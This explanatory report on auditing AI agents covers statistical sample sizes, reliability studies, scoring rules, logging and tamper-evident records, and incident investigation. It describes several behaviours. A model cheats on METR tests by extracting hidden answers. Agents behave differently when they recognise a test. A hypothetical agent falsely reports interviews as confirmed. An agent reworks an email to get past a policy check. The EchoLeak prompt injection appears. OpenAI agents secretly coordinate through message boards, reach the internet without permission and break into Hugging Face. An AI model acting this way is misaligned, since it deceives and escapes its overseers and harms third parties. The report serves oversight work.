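Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, but also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for harm in a trial. The same question applies to an agent audit, because if the auditor's scoring method catches only half of the violations, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

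Comparing two conditions usually takes more runs. For violation rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each condition is approximately

n = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)² × 7.85.

The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size being tested. To tell a 10% rate from a 15% rate, the auditor needs 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025 × 7.85 = 683 runs per condition. A slightly more exact formula gives 686, so about 690 is a sensible number to plan for. Telling 10% from 30% takes only about 60 runs per condition.

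These figures assume independent runs, and repeats of one task are not independent evidence about tasks in general. Medical researchers have the same problem when they randomise whole practices instead of patients, because patients at one practice tend to get similar treatment. The trial protocol *Optimizing antibiotic prescribing for acutely ill children in primary care* therefore enlarges the sample by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of patients per practice and ρ is the correlation between them. For an agent, n repeats of one task with correlation r have an effective sample size of

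n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

If repeated runs of a task have a correlation of r = 0.5, ten runs provide as much information as about 1.8 independent runs (10 ÷ 5.5). Even a thousand runs of that task would provide slightly less information than two independent runs.

A correlation of 0.5 between runs on the same question is realistic. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured values from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools. However, one of the paper's formulas for the margin of error treats all runs as independent. In 64 runs on each of 26 of GAIA's hardest questions, GPT-5 with search answered correctly 44.2% of the time. The formula would give this result a margin of ±2.4 points. With the measured correlation of 0.629, the 1,664 runs provide only as much information as about 41 independent runs, and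 the margin for other questions of that kind is about ±15 points.

An agent that gets the same result every time on each task will have a high correlation (r), which is partly good for the user. But extra repeats then give the auditor little information about new tasks. If the audit concerns one fixed task, each repeat can count in full. If both conditions use the same tasks, comparing the results task by task removes much of the variation caused by differences in difficulty.

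With a fixed budget, adding tasks is generally better than adding repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that spreading 400 runs over 100 tasks gives a standard error 68% lower than spreading them over ten. That figure assumes a higher correlation between runs of the same task than any they measured on GAIA, but at a correlation of 0.5 the reduction is still 65%. The auditor still needs a few repeats per task, because consistency can't be measured from one run.

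Repeated testing is affordable for short tasks. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000, or $1.84 per run on average. At that price, 690 runs in each of two conditions would cost about $2,500. Long tasks and expensive models would cost far more.

### What the evidence shows about reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, using GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They excluded another 24 airline tasks because of known errors. Over that period, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA.

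To measure consistency, they gave each task a score of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the scores. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the measure is only useful alongside accuracy. It also slightly overstates consistency with so few runs, since an agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of zero.

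Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Most handled simulated tool failures well, but many were sensitive to rewording. A test result for the hiring agent using "fill four interview slots" might therefore not hold when a recruiter types "find me four people to interview".

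The general finding is credible, but the study used only two benchmarks and one harness for each. Its newest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are also older than those in Hagar's election study.

Stable scores can also be wrong, and auditors may have to read the agents' logs to find out. Kapoor and colleagues searched their logs with an AI tool and checked a sample of its findings by hand. They found that a standard τ-bench harness included benchmark tasks among the examples it gave the model, so they discarded the results from that harness. In eight other cases, agents found the benchmark's answers online. Repeating those tests would not have exposed the problem, because an agent that has the answer will tend to succeed every time.

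### Scoring the same runs in different ways

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on scoring. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

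| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The same runs therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20, and METR does not regard any of them as robust. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate. METR also believes that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another team would need those as well as the scoring rule to reproduce the result.

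A hiring audit could have the same problem. Suppose that in 100 runs the agent properly fills all four slots in 60, fails in 20, and in the other 20 marks interviews as confirmed although no candidate has replied. Its success rate is 60% if the auditor counts the false confirmations as failures, 75% if the auditor discards them, and 80% if the auditor counts them as successes. Auditors can't safely base scores on the agent's own report of completion. Jarmak describes a test in which one model submitted work in every run, but an external check accepted only 44% of it.

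The rules must also cover an agent that stops and asks for help. Pan and colleagues would count this as reliable behaviour when the agent lacks the information to continue. Some web benchmarks, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details, even though these outcomes are very different for an employer.

Auditors should write the scoring rules before they see the results. If they have to change a rule later, perhaps because the agent cheats in a way nobody anticipated, they should publish the results under both versions.

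### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if its input contains signs of a test. In the hiring example, the signs might be candidates with generic names, an empty calendar or a web page saved two years ago. The model could follow the approval rule carefully during the test and ignore it in actual hiring. It could also behave worse in the test, for example by treating it as a puzzle in which any trick is acceptable.

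Repeating a test more times doesn't correct for an agent that behaves differently when it recognises the test. Suppose an agent would break a rule in 5% of real runs but never in runs it recognises as tests, and it recognises nine out of ten test runs. The auditor would measure a violation rate of about 0.5%. With 3,000 independent runs, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.25% to 0.75%. The result would be precise and highly repeatable, but the interval would exclude the true rate of 5%.

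METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. It didn't report how often this happened, so an auditor can't tell from its report how much this behaviour distorts a result. METR also worries that if future models show less bad behaviour in evaluations, they may have learned to evade detection.

Some methods that make a test repeatable probably also make it easier for the agent to recognise as a test. A clean workspace, frozen web pages and scripted replies remove the clutter of a working office. The auditor could run the same tasks in a tidy environment and in one with realistic emails, old appointments and irrelevant files. A difference in violation rates would be a warning that the agent may be recognising the test, although the clutter might also change its behaviour by making the task harder. If the model's raw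 reasoning is available, the auditor may find mentions of a test there, but a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. The most direct check is to compare test runs with a sample of runs from actual use.

### What a replication package must contain

A replication package is the set of materials that lets another auditor check the findings and, where possible, repeat the tests. For the hiring agent, it should contain:

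- the audit questions, pass criteria and scoring rules, with the date on which the auditor fixed them and any later changes
- the model name requested and returned, the dates of the runs, the model settings, and the exact version of the harness with its instructions, tool definitions and permissions
- the starting state of each run, including the candidate database, memory, mailbox, calendar, saved web pages and scripted replies
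- the full list of tasks, the planned number of repeats, the order of the runs and the reason for stopping
- the trajectory of every run, including crashed and excluded ones, with the reason for each exclusion
- the verdict on each run, and the scoring code or instructions; if a model did the scoring, its version and a comparison with human verdicts
- the analysis code and the results for each task, from which others can estimate the correlation between repeats
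- a list of anything withheld, and of the changes that would make the results out of date

The last item can reuse the scope's triggers for a new audit and add a change in the documents the agent draws on, a trigger that Pan and colleagues name.

The auditor can't publish real CVs and emails, but could publish the invented test data and the code, and let a second auditor inspect the confidential trajectories under the employer's access rules. The audit report should then state which findings an outsider can check using only the published material.

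Publishing formulas and code is useful even when the original team is careful. Four readers found a mistake in the consistency calculation in an early version of Rabanser and colleagues' paper, and the team corrected it. Kapoor and colleagues have released their harness and the logs of all their runs, so others can apply different scoring rules without paying for the runs again. The logs become more important once a provider retires a model, because outsiders can no longer repeat the tests but can still rescore the stored runs.

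## Keeping records that an auditor can use

Repeated tests can show how often the hiring agent writes to people without approval, but not whether it did so on a particular day. The auditor needs a record made at the time to establish that, and the deployer has to decide what to record before anyone knows what the dispute will be about.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, compare three ways of finding out who uses agents, and where, why and how.

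An agent identifier is a label on an agent's output that shows the recipient that an AI agent was involved, and possibly which one. It could be one line in the header of a request to the CV bank. The deployer has to choose which outputs carry the label, who can see it and how specific it is. A specific label can link to details such as the agent's goal, its tools and the people responsible for it, so if the CV bank received a complaint, it could trace a search back to the employer. The label does not record what the agent did with the search results.

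Real-time monitoring checks each action as it happens and can stop it. The monitor doesn't have to store anything, just as a chat service can delete abusive messages without keeping the conversation. This appeals to business customers who worry about confidentiality. Real-time monitoring works best for clear rules, such as a limit on which tools an agent may use, because the monitor has to decide immediately. But if the monitor keeps no records, an auditor can't check its decisions later.

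Activity logs store some of an agent's inputs and outputs. *Visibility into AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that continually finds, interviews and hires people. Bias in such an agent could take a long time to notice, and by then the employer may have replaced the agent with another that inherited its memory. The logs may therefore have to outlast the agent, and an auditor may have to combine the logs of several successive agents.

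Chan and colleagues suggest these measures as options for further study and do not call for adopting them immediately. They focus on agents that a company runs for its users, because someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can leave out all three measures. They do not say how much detail a log needs to support a finding.

### Five conditions for a verdict

*Auditable Agents* answers that question by working backwards from the auditor's conclusion, which it writes as

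V = (s, c, ν, r, σ).

Here s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is the finding that the action complied with or violated a rule, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is whatever protects the record from alteration. Each element depends on a separate property of the record.

In the paper's main example, a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. It later emerges that a policy check had blocked the agent's first attempt to send an email. The agent then changed the text, and a person approved the second version.

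Suppose the company's log has only three lines, one each for the database query, the outside request and the sent email. Each line records a tool name and a time. The company allows the agent to send email only during office hours and only after approval.

| Condition | What the auditor must be able to establish | One metric | Result for this log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record | 3 of 5; the blocked attempt and the approval are missing |
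| Lifecycle coverage | The phases of the run, including retries, approvals and handovers | Share of phases that the record shows | 2 of 4; it shows data gathering and sending, but not the blocked attempt or the approval |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action complied with the rules | Share of rules that the record can settle | 1 of 2; it settles office hours but not approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible, from the tool back to the person who set the task | Share of relevant actions with a complete chain | 0 of 5; no line names the employee |
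| Evidence integrity | Whether someone could have altered the record unnoticed | A four-level scale, from no protection to digital signatures | Lowest level, if the log is an ordinary editable table |

A poor log can score well on the first metric. If the log listed all five actions but gave only the tool names, it would score 100%, but the auditor still could not read the email. *Auditable Agents* therefore adds a second metric, the share of necessary details that the log keeps for each recorded action.

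A system counts as auditable if its scores pass thresholds chosen for the deployment, but the paper gives no guidance on where to set them. The metrics are also hard to apply to a disputed run. The first one divides by the number of relevant actions the agent actually took, which an auditor can't determine from the log alone. The auditor can measure that number in a test environment that records every call independently, but must then assume that logging works equally well in production.

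Even a complete chain of responsibility shows only who asked whom to act. Hu and colleagues define a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm in the run as it happened, minus its probability without that party's decisions. In the earlier salary example, the hidden text's contribution, estimated from replays, would be about 0.40. An auditor can estimate a party's contribution by replay only if the log contains the exact input the model received at the step being replayed, so a log of tool calls alone is not enough.

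### A rule that more logging cannot settle

An auditor who checks a record against a rule can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is not enough to decide. The rule "approval before sending" shows how the third case arises.

Suppose the company improves its log to record the full details of every tool call, 10,000 of them a day. Employees approve emails in a separate chat program, so the log doesn't include approvals. If the agent sent the email at 10:03, the log would be identical whether an employee approved it at 10:02 or nobody approved it, and no analysis of the log could show which had happened. To distinguish the two cases, the log needs an approval field rather than more entries of the same kind.

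*Auditable Agents* states the general result: if a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, the rule is undecidable from that record. The paper admits that this is "not a deep result", but it has a practical consequence. The deployer should write the rules first and derive the log's fields from them. For the hiring agent's rule about writing to people who have not applied, the log needs at least:

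- whether the recipient had applied
- the exact message
- who approved or refused it, and when
- which version of the message that person saw

A blank approval field shows that nobody approved the message only if the software reliably fills in the field whenever someone gives approval. Otherwise, the field could also be blank because the logging failed.

This method covers only rules that a machine can check from recorded fields, such as a ban on contacting outside services after reading a certain category of data unless the agent has first removed the sensitive parts. It does not cover a rule against revealing anything that could identify a customer, because someone has to judge what the words reveal. The complaint about the email may well involve a rule of this kind. If so, the log would contain the text, but a person would still have to decide whether the disclosure was improper.

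### What a missing first attempt hides

If the log omits a blocked attempt to send an email, the auditor sees only a database query followed by the email that went out, which looks routine. Recording the attempt lets the auditor see that this email was a second try, and the auditor then has to find out what changed. If the agent removed the customer's account number from the first draft, the check did its job. If the agent moved the number into an attachment that the check doesn't read, the agent got around the check.

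An employee who approved the second draft knowing that the first had been blocked accepted a known risk, but one who saw only the second may have thought it was an ordinary message. The record should therefore include both drafts, the reason for the block and what the approver saw on the screen.

When a phase is missing from the log, it may never have happened, or the software may have failed to record it. Marking the start and end of each phase would help, because if the log shows that a policy check began but contains no result, the auditor at least knows that something is missing. *Auditable Agents* leaves this as an open measurement problem.

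### Protecting the record from changes

The company under investigation often keeps the log, so the auditor needs some assurance that nobody has edited it. An append-only log accepts new entries but does not let anyone change, remove or reorder old ones. Software enforces these limits, so an administrator can bypass them by editing the underlying file directly, and the entries will not show the change.

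A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash is a short string computed from a piece of data, and changing the data in practice always produces a different string. The prototype logging library that Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) present in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* works like this:

1. The software combines the first entry with a fixed starting value and computes a hash, h₁.
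2. It combines the second entry with h₁ to compute h₂, the third with h₂ to compute h₃, and so on.
3. To check the log, the auditor recomputes every hash in order. If someone has changed the second entry, the result no longer matches the stored h₂.

In a signed log, the software also signs each entry or batch of entries with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those entries. The table shows what an auditor could detect from the log alone.

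| What happens | Append-only log | Hash chain | Signed hash chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator edits one entry in the stored file | Not detected | Detected | Detected |
| An administrator edits an entry and recomputes all later hashes | Not applicable | Not detected | Detected, unless the administrator has the key |
| An administrator deletes the newest entries from the file | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
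| The software never logs an action | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| The software logs something false | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

An auditor who replays the chain can't tell whether someone has cut entries from the end of a log kept in one place, because a chain that loses its last ten entries is still valid. Ojewale and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log. They also mention depositing hashes with an outside service, which would help. If the company deposits the latest hash every hour, it can't rewrite older entries without causing a mismatch, although it could still change anything added since the last deposit.

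Log entries need protection against tampering from the moment the software writes them. A company that signs last year's log today can show only that nobody has changed it since the signing. To look for actions that were never logged or entries that were false from the start, the auditor has to compare the log with someone else's records, such as the mail provider's.

### Evidence that such records are feasible

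*Auditable Agents* supports its case with three sets of results, all from tools that members of the same group developed.

The first is a code scan of six prominent open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings. The scanner rated 269 of them critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. Nearly two-thirds concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. The paper argues that systems with such basic flaws are unlikely to keep trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the number of findings is only a proxy for auditability, since a project with many security flaws could still keep a detailed log.

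The raw count may also be much higher than the number of real problems. When a later version of the scanner examined OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, its automatic triage classed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives. Most of these reflected deliberate design choices in OpenClaw, so the proportion may differ for the six projects.

The second set of results comes from Aegis, a gate that intercepts each tool call before it runs. Aegis allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed, hash-chained record of the decision. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay is negligible and not a good reason to go without records.

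The results on accuracy are weaker. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set, but even if those had been a random sample of real attacks, by the rule of three its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%. It also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an agent that made 100 harmless calls in a run would have about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm, if errors were independent. Employees who are interrupted that often may start approving requests without reading them. Aegis records which component made a call, but only part of the chain of delegation behind it.

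The third set concerns missing logs. A method called implicit execution tracing slightly alters each agent's choice of words in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote each part of a joint text. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, its score for naming the agent was only 22% to 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for competing methods. The method has to be in place before the agents start writing. It can help establish which agent wrote the email that disclosed customer data, but not whether anyone approved it.

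Nobody in this work fully audited a deployed agent, and none of the systems was a commercial product, as *Auditable Agents* acknowledges. The results are good evidence that keeping detailed, protected records is technically practical, but no one has yet tested whether such records help auditors reach better verdicts.

### The Auditability Card

The paper also proposes an Auditability Card, a short disclosure to accompany an agent in the way a model card accompanies a model. It asks six questions:

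1. Which relevant actions does the system record?
2. Which phases of a run does the record cover?
3. Which rules can a machine check from it?
4. How much of the chain of responsibility does it show?
5. What protects it from modification?
6. What happens if logs are missing or separated from the output they describe?

Some answers on the sample card for Aegis are unflattering. The record does not cover chains of delegation, and there is no built-in way to recover missing logs. An employer choosing between two hiring agents could learn a good deal from such answers before signing a contract.

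However, the supplier fills in the card, so someone still has to check it. An auditor could do this with fairly little effort by having the agent carry out 50 known actions in a test environment, including a few blocked attempts and refused approvals, and then counting how many can be reconstructed from the log.

### Records of changes and of delegation

The record of a run may not explain why the agent had access to an email account. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail for the whole life of a model, from training and evaluation to deployment and later configuration changes. It also covers human decisions: approvals, waivers of normal controls, and formal statements about matters such as licensing. For each decision, the trail includes the owner, the reasons and any conditions.

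In one example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators need to know which version was running, which instructions were in force and who had approved the release. In many organisations, that information is scattered across email threads, configuration files and engineering tools. Keeping it in a single record would let investigators look it up by date.

An agent's auditor needs both kinds of record, linked by a common identifier for the deployment. "Approval" means something different in each, so a manager's approval to deploy the hiring agent in March does not show that a recruiter approved a particular email in June. Ojewale and colleagues state that the trail gives the order of events but does not show that one caused another. They demonstrate that the software works, but leave how auditors and developers would use it to future research.

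Neither kind of record is enough when agents from several companies work together. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and receives a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The user's agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which had contacted an airline's. To find out which agent was at fault, the user needs records that connect the original request to the final purchase.

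Their proposal has each participant record its own part and attach a shared identifier. It defines four types of record, which in the hiring example would look like this:

- An interaction record contains the recruiter's instruction to fill four slots.
- An action record shows that the mail service received a request to send a message.
- A delegation record shows that the hiring agent passed the CV search to another agent, with permission to read but not to write.
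- An authorisation transition record shows that the recruiter later allowed the agent to contact people who had not applied.

The last type is especially useful because an agent's permissions can change during a run. By reading these records in order, an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do when it sent the message.

The proposal also distinguishes two kinds of assurance. Attestation provides evidence about the software and configuration that produced a record. A transparency log shows that the record existed when someone registered it and has not changed since. The service that keeps the records should be independent of the agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that none of this helps if an outside service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators collude.

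The document is an early proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The version of 7 September 2026 is an individual draft with no formal standing in the IETF's standards process, and it expires on 11 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) also requested an IETF session on the subject, which the IETF declined on 6 July. An employer therefore can't yet ask suppliers to comply with such a standard, but it could require the four record types in its contracts.

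### Storage and surveillance

The simplest objection to keeping these records is the amount of data they produce, some of which is avoidable. At each step, a harness typically sends the model the earlier steps again. For a run of 100 equally long steps, a log that stores every input in full holds 5,050 steps' worth of text. Storing each piece once, with a record of which pieces went into each input, reduces that to about 100.

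Reading the logs is harder than storing them. Ojewale and colleagues expect systems in continuous use to generate millions of records, which people can examine only with software that filters and summarises them. Keeping a random tenth of the runs would be enough to estimate how often many events occur, but there would be a 90% chance that the run in a particular dispute had not been kept. A better compromise is to keep tool calls, approvals and configuration details for every run, and to delete the bulkier content sooner where the risk is low. Before deleting that content, the deployer should check which rules an auditor would need it to assess.

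Surveillance is a more serious objection. Chan and colleagues point out that if people hand much of their work to agents, information about the agents becomes information about the people. Companies that run agents for many users would be a convenient source of this information for a government. The hiring company's log records how quickly each recruiter approves messages and how often they overrule the agent, so a manager could use it to rank recruiters. But an auditor has a good reason to want the same data, because a recruiter who approves 40 messages in a minute is probably not reading them.

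The employer can reduce this risk by replacing recruiters' names with codes and keeping the key to the codes elsewhere. It can also store the content of messages separately and put only a hash in the protected log. It can then delete a candidate's CV without breaking the chain, although the auditor will know only that a document existed. Even from a hash, someone can guess a short item, such as a salary, by hashing every likely value, unless the software adds a secret random string first. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that registering a hash with an outside service also reveals when an interaction took place.

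These measures limit what a log reveals, but they can't prevent an employer from misusing a log that it has a legitimate reason to keep. Preventing that requires rules on who may read the log and for what purpose. Ojewale and colleagues also recommend recording each inspection of the log.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many agents write out reasoning before they act, and an auditor will want to read it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that AI agents, unlike human agents, can automatically produce detailed records of their activities, but remain black boxes in important respects. It also cites a warning that their written reasoning is growing longer and more complicated, with thousands of words for a single action. Some of this reasoning may never reach the log, because the format that Kühlewind and Birkholz envisage can include it only where the model exposes it.

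The more fundamental problem is that the written reasoning may leave out what influenced the action. Suppose the hiring agent rejects a candidate and writes that she lacks experience. The auditor replays that step 100 times with the web search result the agent saw and 100 times without it. The agent rejects her in 70 of the replays with the search result and 20 of those without it, and every rejection mentions only her lack of experience. The search result clearly affected the decision, but an auditor who relied on the written reasoning would not have known.

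So a statement in the agent's reasoning is stronger evidence than an omission. If the agent writes that approval would take too long and then sends the message without it, the text is useful evidence that the breach was deliberate, though the tool call and the missing approval prove the breach itself. If the agent writes nothing about a candidate's age, that is very weak evidence that age played no part.

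The same caution applies to summaries an agent writes for the people who supervise it. For example, a recruiter may approve a message because the agent described it as a reply to an applicant, when the recipient had never applied. The auditor can discover this only if the log contains both the agent's description and the message it sent.

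## Reviewing behaviour and investigating incidents after deployment

Suppose the hiring agent emails someone without the required approval in one run out of 2,000. An auditor who tests it 300 times before launch has an 86% chance of missing this. If a large recruitment firm then uses the agent for 100,000 runs a month, about 50 will contain a violation. Someone has to find those runs after deployment, even though the auditor may have had good reason to approve the agent.

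Pre-launch tests can also miss behaviour that arises only when many agents run at once. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Testing one agent alone could not have shown what they would do together. Jenkins and colleagues leave open when one-time certification is enough and when assurance must be continuous, but an agent that keeps memories and shares services with other agents needs continuous assurance.

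Reviewers decide which events to look for, choose or screen runs, read the suspicious ones, trace the causes, and repeat the work whenever the agent changes.

### Deciding which events to look for

An incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm, and a hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, take these definitions from the OECD. Reviewers should look for hazards as well, because they give the employer a chance to act before anyone is harmed. For the hiring agent, the list might include:

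- a breach of the written permissions
- a blocked attempt, or a recruiter's refusal to approve a message
- an unusual workaround after a tool fails
- a complaint from a candidate, or a recruiter's decision to overrule the agent
- any message from one run to another that the design does not provide for

Some of these events can be found without anyone reading the logs. If the log has a reliable approval field, a simple query can find every unapproved email in all 100,000 runs. Sampling and screening are for events that take judgement to identify, such as an email that reveals something confidential about another candidate. The numbers below assume a violation of this kind that still occurs in one run out of 2,000.

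### Screening 100,000 runs

By the earlier formula for independent runs, a random sample of 500 runs has a 22% chance of containing at least one violation. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 6,000 runs. Reading those at ten minutes each would take 1,000 hours a month, and the reviewers would expect to find three of the 50 violations.

An automated reader, typically a language model with a description of the event, can screen every run. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the runs with a violation, and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it also flags 1% of the harmless runs. Each month it would flag

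50 × 0.90 = 45 runs with a violation, and

99,950 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 harmless runs.

People would then have to check about 1,045 runs, which would take 174 hours, and would find 45 violations instead of three. But they would see about 22 false alarms for every real violation and might start dismissing alerts too quickly. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the number of runs to check to about 145. That would probably help more than perfect sensitivity, which would find only five more violations.

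The people who check the flagged runs may also take shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on 17 experienced software developers' accounts of how they supervise coding agents. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A recruiter could make the same mistake by treating four booked interviews as proof that the run went well. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the results may not represent other workplaces.

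Reviewers should also read a random selection of the runs that the screener did not flag, since this may reveal kinds of failure that nobody described to it. However, such a sample gives little information about how many violations the screener misses. If reviewers read 500 unflagged runs and find no violations, the violation rate could still be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three, or nearly 600 violations among the 98,955 unflagged runs. The screener's true sensitivity could then be as low as 7%.

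Planting known cases is a better way to measure sensitivity. The employer could stage 200 violations in a test environment and mix their trajectories with the real ones. If the screener flagged 180 of the planted violations, its sensitivity would be between about 85% and 94%, but this estimate would not apply to violations that look very different from the planted ones.

### Random, risk-based and complaint-led samples

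Reviewers can find more violations for the same effort if they know which runs are more likely to contain them. Suppose 5,000 of the month's runs occur within a day of a deadline, and those runs contain 30 of the 50 violations. A random sample of 500 from this group has about a 95% chance of including at least one violation, compared with 22% for a sample of the same size from all runs.

The violation rate in the risky group is 0.6%, which is 12 times the overall rate, so reviewers must not report it as the rate for the agent. They have to sample the other runs too and weight each group by its share of the total:

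0.05 × 0.6% + 0.95 × 0.021% = 0.05%.

Complaints can reveal harms that nobody had thought to look for. But a candidate who lost an interview because of a namesake's web page probably doesn't know the reason. People also differ in how willing they are to complain, so a group that complains less has not necessarily been treated better.

| Way of choosing runs | Main use | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
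| Random | Estimating how often an event occurs | Rare events, unless the sample is very large |
| Risk-based | Finding more violations for the same effort | Violations in runs that nobody considered risky |
| Complaint-led | Finding harms that reviewers had not anticipated | Harms that the affected people cannot see or do not report |

All three methods miss harm that does not appear in the log, such as when the search fails to return a qualified candidate or the harness fails to record an action. Reviewers could read all 100,000 runs without finding either problem. To detect such harm, they need the outside estimates and other firms' records described earlier, or a test with matched candidates planted in the database.

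### A method for investigating an incident

Once reviewers have confirmed a serious event, they need to find out why it happened. Ezell and colleagues adapt methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, which treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. They divide the possible causes into three groups:

- System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next, such as its training, system prompt and harness.
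- Contextual factors are the conditions of the particular run: the task, the tools and the information the agent received.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry the action out. Ezell and colleagues use the term to classify observable behaviour and do not assume that an agent has a human-like mind.

For an unapproved email from the hiring agent, an investigator might start with these hypotheses:

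| Factor | Possible cause | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training rewarded filled slots more than obedience to rules | The developer's training records and change log |
| System | The harness sent emails without checking for approval | The harness code and its component logs |
| Contextual | The approval service was down | The service's error records |
| Contextual | The CV bank wrongly listed the person as an applicant | The search result as the agent received it |
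| Cognitive | The agent received the rule but did not apply it | The model's full input, its written reasoning and replays |

Several of these could be true at once. Cognitive errors come last in the chain, and Ezell and colleagues trace them to system and contextual factors. An investigator who concludes only that the agent misunderstood the rule has therefore stopped too early, because the employer still wouldn't know what to change.

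Public information is rarely enough to tell such causes apart. In the EchoLeak case, security researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the problem, but Ezell and colleagues could not determine from public documents whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. These errors might need different remedies, so Ezell and colleagues want developers to include basic facts in every incident report, such as the model version and the tools involved, and to keep complete logs for investigators who ask for them.

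Investigators should preserve the trajectory, memory, configuration and model version before anyone repairs the system. They can then build a timeline from several parties' records, list the possible causes, and replay the critical step with each suspected cause removed. Finally, they should search other runs for the same event, since the one they discovered may not be the first.

METR's proposed approach focuses on what an incident reveals about the agents' general tendencies. According to Tom's Guide, it involves examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. An investigator would ask which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they concealed their actions or worked together. The investigator would also ask whether the behaviour is part of a wider pattern, whether the agents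 would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. Ezell and colleagues' method is probably enough for a single unapproved email, but METR's further questions become important when the same model runs in many places.

### How OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face incident

The Hugging Face incident began during tests of cyber capabilities, in which agents had to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI describes several earlier warnings in its technical report. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal service for installing software packages. Late that month, an internal team saw this message board in use and agents reaching the internet without permission.

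On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cyber evaluation and found the board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after heavy traffic from agents had knocked out the package service, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand the board's significance, and agents had built a new board by 8 July.

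The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's response began on 19 July with an alert about activity against its own infrastructure, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating the alert, responders found Hugging Face credentials in some preserved files. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and the companies realised they might be investigating the same incident.

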